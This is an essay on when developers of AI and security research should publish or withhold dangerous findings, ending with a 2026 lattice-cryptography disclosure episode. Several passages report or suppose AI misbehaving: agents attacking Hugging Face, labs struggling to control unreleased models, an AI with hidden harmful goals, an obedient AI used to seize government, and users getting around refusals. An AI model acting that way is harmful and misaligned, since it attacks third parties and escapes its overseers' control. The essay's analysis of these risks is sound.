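A developer that discovers a dangerous capability usually doesn't know how long the finding would stay secret when it decides whether to publish. Publication may help people who want to misuse the finding, but it may also help those trying to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare the two effects.

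In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Drawing on computer security, critics argued that attackers would soon build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe, who wrote after this dispute, accept that the critics' arguments often hold for software flaws but doubt that they apply to AI research.

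### What attackers gain

Publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have discovered the knowledge anyway or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They say a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, and disregard the chance that others are about to publish the same result. Otherwise every team could excuse itself by pointing to the next one. This makes sense for a field that can agree on a rule, but a single developer with no influence over its competitors still has to consider whether its silence would achieve anything.

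The attacker must also be able to use the knowledge. Some findings contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, they can use a system that detects fake text to practise evading detection.

Publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of an AI publication help different people in this range. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper, and model weights help those who could not afford the training. A developer can therefore avoid helping many attackers by publishing less, although other people often later build easier-to-use tools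 from a published idea.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may already know what a publication would tell them. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but it adds little when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology. If the finding is new to defenders, its value depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether one exists, and how much it costs to put in place.

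Software usually meets these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. Publication therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

In other fields, defenders can do less with what is published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Publishing how to make a new virus is worse still if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. Nuclear research gives defenders almost no help, because knowing how to build a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

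Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often resembles these harder cases because AI can imitate people. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. But their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so a finding that fails their test could still be worth publishing.

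### A cyber capability and a biological one

Shevlane and Dafoe drew their main examples from AI that writes text or imitates voices. In 2026, much of the concern about AI involves hacking, where defenders can respond faster. The table applies their factors to a model that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software and to a hypothetical one that redesigns a virus so that existing vaccines no longer protect against it.

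| Factor | Finding software flaws | Redesigning a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the ability anyway? | Probably, once open-weight models catch up | Less certain, since fewer people are trying |
| What else do they need? | Little, if the model also writes the attack | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| Does the knowledge help defenders? | Yes, it shows what to repair | Partly, it shows what a vaccine should cover |
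| How quickly can they respond? | Often within weeks | Much more slowly, and sometimes not at all |
| Can the response reach everyone? | Mostly, through automatic updates | Only through mass vaccination |

The individual flaws that the hacking model finds should go to the software's makers first and to the public after a fix. The ability to find flaws is harder to handle because no patch removes it. Anyone with the weights could search any program, including old ones that nobody maintains. But open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, so keeping the weights private may delay attackers by little more than that. A proposal published by Lawfare would use flaw-finding systems to patch software before hackers can get such systems. Without those patches, the delay would mostly postpone attacks rather than prevent them.

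The virus model poses less immediate danger, since most people who obtained its designs could not make the viruses. The main risk comes from trained biologists who have a laboratory but could not have produced the designs themselves. Vaccine developers could also use the designs, but they would have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and an attacker might choose a different change to the virus. The designs stay dangerous for longer than a software flaw, because they remain usable until most people are immune. These are reasons to withhold the designs, the method and the weights, while telling health authorities enough to prepare. Withholding them works only until someone else builds such a model, which might take as little compute as AlphaFold did.

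### Bostrom on openness

Publication also affects competition between developers, which Shevlane and Dafoe leave aside. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what would happen if developers generally shared their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

He expects the short-run effects to be mostly good, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it. Over a somewhat longer period, a rule that forced companies to publish might discourage investment but would also reduce duplicated work, so he does not conclude whether it would speed up or slow down progress. A single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress. He thinks faster progress would be beneficial over these periods, mainly because past technology has been.

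Bostrom's long-run analysis concerns AI that matches or exceeds human ability. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. He imagines a leader that has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. In a close race, a less careful rival might overtake the leader during that time. The leader would also struggle to adopt a safety measure that made its system much slower. Bostrom considers this a serious argument against sharing methods late in the race.

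Openness would also make a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI. This effect too could reverse if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, because published research might allow a tiny team to find that idea and capture the benefits itself.

He views openness about capabilities more favourably because it helps governments and the public prepare and requires no technical detail, though it might intensify the race. Sharing safety methods seems clearly good to him if it reveals little else. He also suggests that developers could publish methods early, when the information would spread anyway, and stop later. But a policy they can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits.

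Leading developers have since stopped publishing most of their methods, but this has not given them the slack that Bostrom hoped for. In November 2026, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, Anthropic said it had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The race might be even closer if they published everything, but even now a leader that waited six months, as in Bostrom's example, could lose its place.

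### Outside scrutiny

Secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking a developer's safety claims. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders may therefore contribute more to safety than to performance.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models and investigates their risks. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she describes how confidentiality limited METR's study of whether companies could lose control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it couldn't simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. When they could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up. During another exercise, a METR employee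 had to hide his findings from his own manager for three weeks.

Companies' own reports don't give outsiders enough information. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds companies' safety claims too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. She adds that competitors could then copy each other's good safety practices, which are legally and socially difficult to share in private.

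*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that shared safety research may improve a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive technology. Companies have a similar commercial concern. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another source said that information a company considers a trade secret can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. A company with sole control over redactions could therefore remove evidence against itself.

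Evaluators can still publish a lot. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She concedes that publishing all AI research would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside audits.

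### Warning the public in time

Governments and the public can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in 2025 that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. OpenAI's delays in releasing o3 and GPT-4 fit that range.

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but they agreed that the public knew too little to debate such laws. They made four proposals in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

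- Developers would tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, as their own safety plans define it, without explaining how they achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement and keep the developer's name secret.
- They would publish the goals and principles that they train models to follow.
- They would publish their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary. Regulators would not have to approve this document.
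- The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

The first proposal separates the fact that a capability exists from the method behind it, but the fact alone can help rivals, as it did after o1. Withholding the developer's name would not prevent this, and observers could probably guess the name when so few companies are at the frontier. An announcement helps rivals most when it reveals something unexpected, and much less when every laboratory is already pursuing the same goal. The proposal also depends on how developers define a major capability, so a developer that sets a high threshold could disclose nothing.

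Developers could avoid alerting rivals by disclosing their AI capabilities only to the government. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues that mandatory transparency could play a critical role even if only officials receive the information. Such limited disclosure would still leave the decisions to a small group.

### Secret research and concentrated power

Kokotajlo's strongest objection to secrecy is that few people would know about a company's progress. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. A company could use AGI to automate AI research and quickly build even stronger systems, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo expects the company to hide this from competitors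 and from anyone who might shut it down. Fewer people would know about it because AI would be doing much of the work.

He predicts that the company would tell the White House, because the president might otherwise side with a whistleblower. A few dozen people would then judge whether the AI was safe, and they would exclude most outside experts as a security risk. This group might not notice if the AI had harmful goals, and could use an obedient AI to take over the US government.

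Companies show signs of moving in this direction. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Axios reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have much more advanced models than they have released and are struggling to control them. Some people in the companies and the research community have discussed using future models only internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two researchers who study the intelligence explosion say companies have often not put safeguards on internal use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a model for release takes time that a company could spend on research.

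Such a project might be hard to hide, because large data centres are visible and a company that needs billions of dollars must show investors some results. Kokotajlo also accepts that secrecy could fail if training required millions of customer interactions, though he considers that unlikely. Close competition would also make a single winner less likely, unless automated research turned a small lead into a large one.

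A further objection is that openness could give terrorists the same technology. Kokotajlo therefore opposes public access to the weights of such systems. He proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally. He admits that some bad actors would learn about capabilities sooner, but guesses that 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower would go into finding problems.

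Patel would go further and prohibit a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by saying that those models are also too dangerous to use in building the next one. His answer is persuasive if the developer can't control the model, but less so if the danger comes from users, since a model may be safe with a few hundred vetted employees but not with millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying to get around its safeguards. Kokotajlo's monitored access reduces this problem.

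### Racing against imagined progress

Rivals who can't see what a developer has achieved may assume the worst. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that merely believing an adversary is months from AGI could destabilise international relations, because states would act on rumours. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to riskier choices in a simplified race. If people react the same way when they wrongly believe they are behind, secrecy could make development more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so secrecy and racing could make each other worse.

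But accurate information can also speed up a race if it shows a rival that the rival really is behind. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness partly for this reason. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is weaker for competing US companies, which don't have a government's spies and might change their plans after an announcement.

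If companies announced only breakthroughs, every announcement would give competitors a reason to speed up. Regularly publishing internal test scores would also show when a rumoured breakthrough had not happened.

### How the balance changes with time

A simple calculation shows why withholding becomes harder to justify. Suppose that withholding a finding for another month prevents harm of size a if attackers still lack it. The delay also costs c, because defenders, researchers and the public remain uninformed. If the secret has a half-life of T months and its holder can't tell whether attackers have found it, the chance that they still lack it after t months is 2^(−t/T). Withholding is then worthwhile as long as:

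a × 2^(−t/T) > c

The harm prevented equals the cost at t = T × log₂(a/c), where a is the initial harm prevented, c is the cost and T is the half-life. If a is four times c, the holder should publish after 12 months when the half-life is six months, and after four months when it is two. Making the finding four times as dangerous adds only two half-lives, extending these periods to 24 and eight months.

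The result depends on the holder not knowing who else has made the discovery. If the holder could be sure that nobody had, and the monthly chance of discovery stayed constant, another month of secrecy would be as useful as the first. In practice, companies often don't know what attackers or rivals have found, and discovery becomes more likely as training gets cheaper and public research approaches the same finding. Secrecy may also do more harm over time, because once attackers have the finding, defenders who lack it are exposed.

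Defenders can also change the balance. The harm from publishing a software flaw falls as users install a patch, sometimes close to zero within weeks. A viral design may stay dangerous for years, so withholding it for that long may be right if few people could rediscover it. The developer is a poor judge of how dangerous publication would be and how likely rediscovery is, since it gains commercially from secrecy while other people bear much of the harm secrecy causes.

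## Telling defenders first: staged release and embargoes

A developer that finds something dangerous can tell the people able to reduce the danger before telling everyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. They report a weakness to whoever can fix it and publish the details only after an agreed delay, or embargo. In a staged release, the developer likewise gives a model, or its riskier features, to a few vetted users before releasing it to the public.

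### When a head start works

A head start prevents harm only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers obtain the capability by any route. Attackers need just one route, whether a leak, a theft, their own discovery, a competitor's product or an open-weight model, so the fastest one sets the deadline. If R is the time defenders need and each A is the time until attackers succeed by one route, the condition is:

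R < min(A_leak, A_theft, A_discovery, A_rival, A_open)

Defenders can lose their head start even when a developer guards its weights perfectly, because a competitor may start selling the same ability to anyone three months later.

R covers the whole repair, until the last system that matters is fixed. A software maker may write a patch in a week, but a hospital that installs it six months later is exposed until then. Publishing the patch can also shorten the time defenders have left, because attackers compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed.

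Encryption has to meet a stricter condition, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method. According to WPXI, the NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already copying them. New encryption protects only the messages people send after installing it. If messages must stay secret for a period S, defenders succeed only if R + S is shorter than the time attackers need. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2030 and must keep records private for 20 years is safe only if attackers have no method before 2050.

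### From GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI released GPT-2, the text generator it had at first withheld, in four sizes between February and November 2019. Two Brown University students published their replica of the largest version in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original. The early replica made little difference to defenders because they had no fix to complete before the model became public.

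Claude Mythos Preview was better suited to a staged release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited flaws on its own in almost every program the company tried. That is the developer's own account, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests also showed a large jump in hacking ability.

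Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the institute's tests the same month. Open-weight models took longer, and on the later test of attacks on the Chrome browser the best of them still scored less than half as much as the leading US models. OpenAI, like Anthropic, decides who may use its models, so attackers did not automatically gain the same ability, and defenders probably had more than a few weeks. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. If a model finds flaws faster than maintainers can write patches, the list of known, unrepaired flaws grows, and attackers have more reason to steal it.

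In September 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities instead of the whole model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the full cyber abilities. The public can still use everything else the model can do, but the restriction depends on the refusals, and researchers have often found ways around refusals in other models.

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in encryption software were programming mistakes, which each program's maintainers can correct. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had also found flaws in the mathematics itself. It found the attack on HAWK, the proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published both results, neither of which affected any system in use.

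A mathematical flaw in widely used cryptography would be much harder to handle. No patch can correct the mathematics, so every program and device that uses it would have to switch to a different algorithm, and two machines can't use the new one together until both support it. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each told the US government about weaknesses of this kind. The public heard about them in the same week as a separate, much more theoretical result from Anthropic, and many people confused the two.

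### Anthropic's lattice papers

The theoretical result reached outsiders first. On the night of 15 November 2026, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in the chat channel of about 20 cryptographers who were meeting the next day for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The employee had declined an invitation to the workshop. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, the message was informal, and the employee asked that the paper be shared only with close collaborators. The participants stopped what they were doing and studied it overnight.

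The paper was about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers use them for post-quantum cryptography. NIST has adopted two lattice-based standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them efficient but may give attackers something to exploit. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, typically alongside an older algorithm, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

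Several people who received the paper joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, which published an assessment on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the paper's importance lies in how the cost of an attack grows. Let n be the size of each structured component of the lattice and k the number of components. For a fixed k, a quantum computer running the new attack would take this many steps:

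n^O(log n)

The result surprised experts because it meant that making the components larger would add far less security than designers had assumed. As a simplified comparison, if an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

The simplified formula leaves out factors that are enormous in the real attack. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are still impractical. Designers strengthen ML-KEM and ML-DSA by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the standards don't depend on the kind of growth that the attack undermines. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether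 they can make it a threat to the standards.

Three other papers that Anthropic released at the same time raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient and lack the algebraic pattern. The company reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, but said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen.

Experts had little time to check all this. Martin wrote on 1 December that no independent human mathematicians had yet verified the proofs. Anthropic had also published them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the claims in the papers. CIRG also used AI models to help estimate the cost of the attack. A mistake in the main proof would probably mean that the attack doesn't work, which would be good news for users of the standards, but a mistake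 in the reassuring papers would matter more.

### How a harmless result caused alarm

Nobody could carry out the lattice attack, so defenders had nothing urgent to repair during the two weeks before publication. The delay gave experts time to assess the work, but it also meant that people outside the workshop could hear that Anthropic had found something important without learning why it was harmless.

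They got one clue from the workshop's programme, when an organiser removed Anthropic's name from a session title. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI laboratories were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading Aaronson. By the last weekend of the month, the rumour was that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048, but the lattice paper was not about RSA-2048.

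Several people then added to the speculation by hinting at what they knew. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted CIRG's name and a link to its website, where the group promised a statement but explained little else. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis later wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to be vague. Also on 29 November, Elon Musk, who has nearly 240 million followers according to CNN, replied to a post about the RSA rumour that he had heard it "from a few people".

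Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Cardano, said he had been briefed on the paper and posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and publishing one lets people prove later that they knew the text without revealing it now. But Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title before hashing it, so anyone who guessed the wording could confirm the guess, and someone had done so by 7:10 the next morning.

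On 30 November NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the first public details, based on conversations with three researchers who had seen the work and asked for anonymity. Anthropic released the papers that evening and said they had no practical consequences for today's security systems. CIRG's assessment followed soon after.

Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained that because of the false alarm many people had lost two days' sleep, drawn up contingency plans and wasted money on consultants. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, one of the cryptographers who had the paper, told CNN that Anthropic's release date kept shifting and that he did not consider the news his to share. A firm date would have shortened the uncertainty, and an agreed sentence saying what the paper was not about would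 have let the people under embargo correct the rumour.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the papers came out, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* described the lattice research under a heading about what prompted the warning. But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

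The NSA called the threat "significant". The same day, it said in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true of an attack that is serious but not yet cheap or easy to use. Still, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the apparently mixed messages left even security experts unsure how worried to be.

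The NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, update the systems that manage their keys and identify equipment they can't patch. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call in a joint statement.

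Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply in the days around these announcements, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. We can't tell how much of this came from the false rumour and how much from the official warning. The fall in cryptocurrencies may have been rational, since Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve cryptography and investors couldn't know whether that was among the weakened systems.

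Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and, according to the companies, are not an immediate threat to the public.

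The companies did not name the affected algorithms, say how much easier the attacks had become, or say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Google withheld its quantum circuits in March, but it published the size of the attack and a proof that others could check. The only public evidence for the newer discoveries is statements by the companies and by government agencies that worked with them, since CIRG's assessment covers only the lattice papers.

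| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Structured lattices, at sizes far beyond those in use | Some cryptography that protects the internet today |
| First official announcement | 30 November, by Anthropic | 2 December, by the NSA |
| Methods | Published, with proofs | Withheld |
| Advice to defenders | Continue the move to post-quantum cryptography | Speed it up |

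Outsiders can narrow down the missing names. Post-quantum standards replace public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic curves, so the advice to adopt them suggests that the weakness is in one of those systems. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a common elliptic curve, according to thezvi. The announcement is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because defenders can't replace an algorithm in public without pointing attackers towards it. It is still weak evidence, since both companies already had a reason to retire elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer would break.

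The undisclosed findings may also explain why Anthropic let the RSA rumour spread. The company probably knew of a weakness in some deployed cryptography by then, so a broad denial could have been false. It could have denied only the claim about RSA, if that claim was false, but when a company that denies every false rumour first declines to comment, it suggests that the rumour is true. Its statement of 30 November covered only the results in the lattice papers. But Anthropic has not given its reasons, and it could have said much sooner, without revealing anything about its other work, that the workshop paper had nothing to do with RSA.

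### Whether defenders can finish in time

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected, with critical systems first. Most other organisations will be slower. US and British authorities aim to complete the upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US federal agencies' most important systems must use post-quantum methods for agreeing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, and that the rest must follow by 2035.

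The half-life formula, 2^(−R/T), roughly estimates the chance that attackers still lack the method when defenders finish. The table measures time from 2 December 2026, uses two assumed values of the half-life T, and includes a one-month software patch for comparison.

| Repair | Months needed | Chance that attackers still lack the method, T = 6 months | Same, T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 1 | 89% | 97% |
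| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | 7 | 45% | 82% |
| Key agreement in important federal systems | 49 | 0.3% | 24% |

Nobody knows the half-life, but the joint statement suggests it isn't long. If the two companies found the same weaknesses, independent discovery took months at most. If they found different ones, current models can probably find more. Open-weight models trail by only months on hacking tests. Advanced mathematics is a different skill, but it would be unwise to count on a lag of several years. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

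Nobody has explained why the weaknesses pose no immediate threat. One possibility is that an attack would take more than the method: it might also need more computing power than almost anyone has, or a quantum computer that nobody has built. Defenders would then have longer than the table suggests, because even if the method leaked, most attackers couldn't use it until algorithms and hardware improved.

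A repair also exists already, and defenders can install it without knowing what is wrong. A programmer needs a description of a software flaw to patch it, but a bank can adopt ML-KEM without learning how anyone would attack its current system. The government could therefore warn everyone at once and still keep the method secret, which a normal embargo doesn't allow. But smaller organisations may lack the staff and money to act on the warning, and Chris Hickman, a security executive quoted in Free Press Journal, expects critical infrastructure to struggle as well.

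Even a fast migration can't protect messages that spies have already copied. If those messages were encrypted with the affected algorithms, the only remaining defence is for the attack to stay secret or too expensive until their contents no longer matter.

The lattice papers complicate this, because the standards that organisations are hurrying to adopt use the structured lattices in which Anthropic has lost some confidence. CIRG still recommends the move, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break more than one. It also wants systems that let operators replace an algorithm quickly. Some cryptocurrency developers prefer to avoid lattices for signatures. The Block's *A complete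 nothingburger* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, said the papers vindicated plans to use only hash-based signatures, which are larger but do not rely on lattices.

### Arguments over what to disclose

Many critics accepted the research but objected to how Anthropic communicated it. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received the papers early, posted that they did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left that reassurance to "random folks like me". Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, thought the lattice results had never needed responsible disclosure and that keeping them secret for weeks had caused the panic. Thezvi replies that some critics then assumed the laboratories had found nothing that mattered, which the NSA's warning soon disproved.

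Glazer's objection is persuasive for the lattice papers. Anthropic could have published a one-paragraph summary on 15 November without helping any attacker, while experts kept checking the proofs. A short delay before publishing anything would be easier to defend if the company was not yet sure that the attack was impractical. Anthropic says it tested whether it could extend the method to a practical attack, but it does not say when it finished those tests.

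The undisclosed weaknesses are a stronger case for secrecy, but a vague warning also has drawbacks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the communications on 2 December. If the companies named the affected algorithms, organisations could replace the weakest ones first and users of other algorithms could stop worrying. Attackers and rival laboratories would also learn where to look, as they did from the news about o1, though they would still have to find the method. The case for naming the algorithms grows as public migrations make them easier to guess, because attackers watch migrations closely while a small company's only administrator may not.

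James Lyne, who runs the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity research and training organisation, wanted the laboratories to dispel the rumours sooner, but he considers the private reports to government a good example of how companies should disclose serious risks. The government agrees, and Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, described cooperation between the companies and the federal government as essential to national security. The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. This brings in people who know what foreign spies are likely to have discovered, but it also gives a say over the timing to an agency that collects foreign intelligence and could itself exploit a weakness in other countries' encryption.

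Cryptographers strongly oppose the idea that AI companies should stop looking for such weaknesses. Blaze (2026), a cryptographer who is otherwise critical of the AI industry, wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers". Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports giving defenders time when a discovery threatens systems in use, but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The companies cite her in their joint statement.

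Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, which Fortune discloses beside her article. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, and most methods for doing that use lattices. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and two companies' separate discoveries of weaknesses support it. But the argument is about research on ciphers, where searching for weaknesses can lead to a stronger standard. It would be much weaker for a search for new viruses that nobody can vaccinate against.

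Cryptographers also want to hear about the attacks that failed. CIRG urges AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. One of its members, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, considers unstructured lattices more secure after Anthropic's work. He could reach that conclusion only because the company reported where it had found no better attack. If laboratories publish only their successes, outsiders can't tell a cipher that survived months of attack by the best models from one that nobody tested. Publishing failures gives attackers little help, although a detailed record could show them which approaches to skip.

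Independent researchers would need access to the models to check such reports. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may slow criminals, but it also restricts academics who test ciphers. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG who is also connected with Duality, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make it more trustworthy. A programme like Project Glasswing could give vetted cryptographers that access, but the companies would still choose who took part, and each new participant could leak a discovery.

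## Classification and other legal powers over AI research

As far as is publicly known, Anthropic and OpenAI chose in December 2026 to withhold their methods of attacking encryption, after consulting the government. Officials would have had trouble ordering them to do so. Four legal powers can keep technical information secret in the United States, but lawmakers designed none of them for AI. Only one automatically makes private research secret, and it covers nuclear weapons and nuclear materials.

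### What existing law can keep secret

Ordinary classification uses the labels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The president sets its rules by executive order. Under the order that Barack Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official must judge that disclosure could damage national security, and the information must concern a listed subject, such as cryptology or weapons of mass destruction. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. A training method that a company develops with its own money therefore falls outside the system, however dangerous it is, unless the company did the work under a classified contract.

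The same limit applies to test results. Officials can classify the results of a government laboratory's tests of a model, but they can't classify the company's own tests of that model without the company's agreement. The NSA could classify its analysis of the encryption weaknesses, but that alone wouldn't stop Anthropic from publishing what its researchers had found independently.

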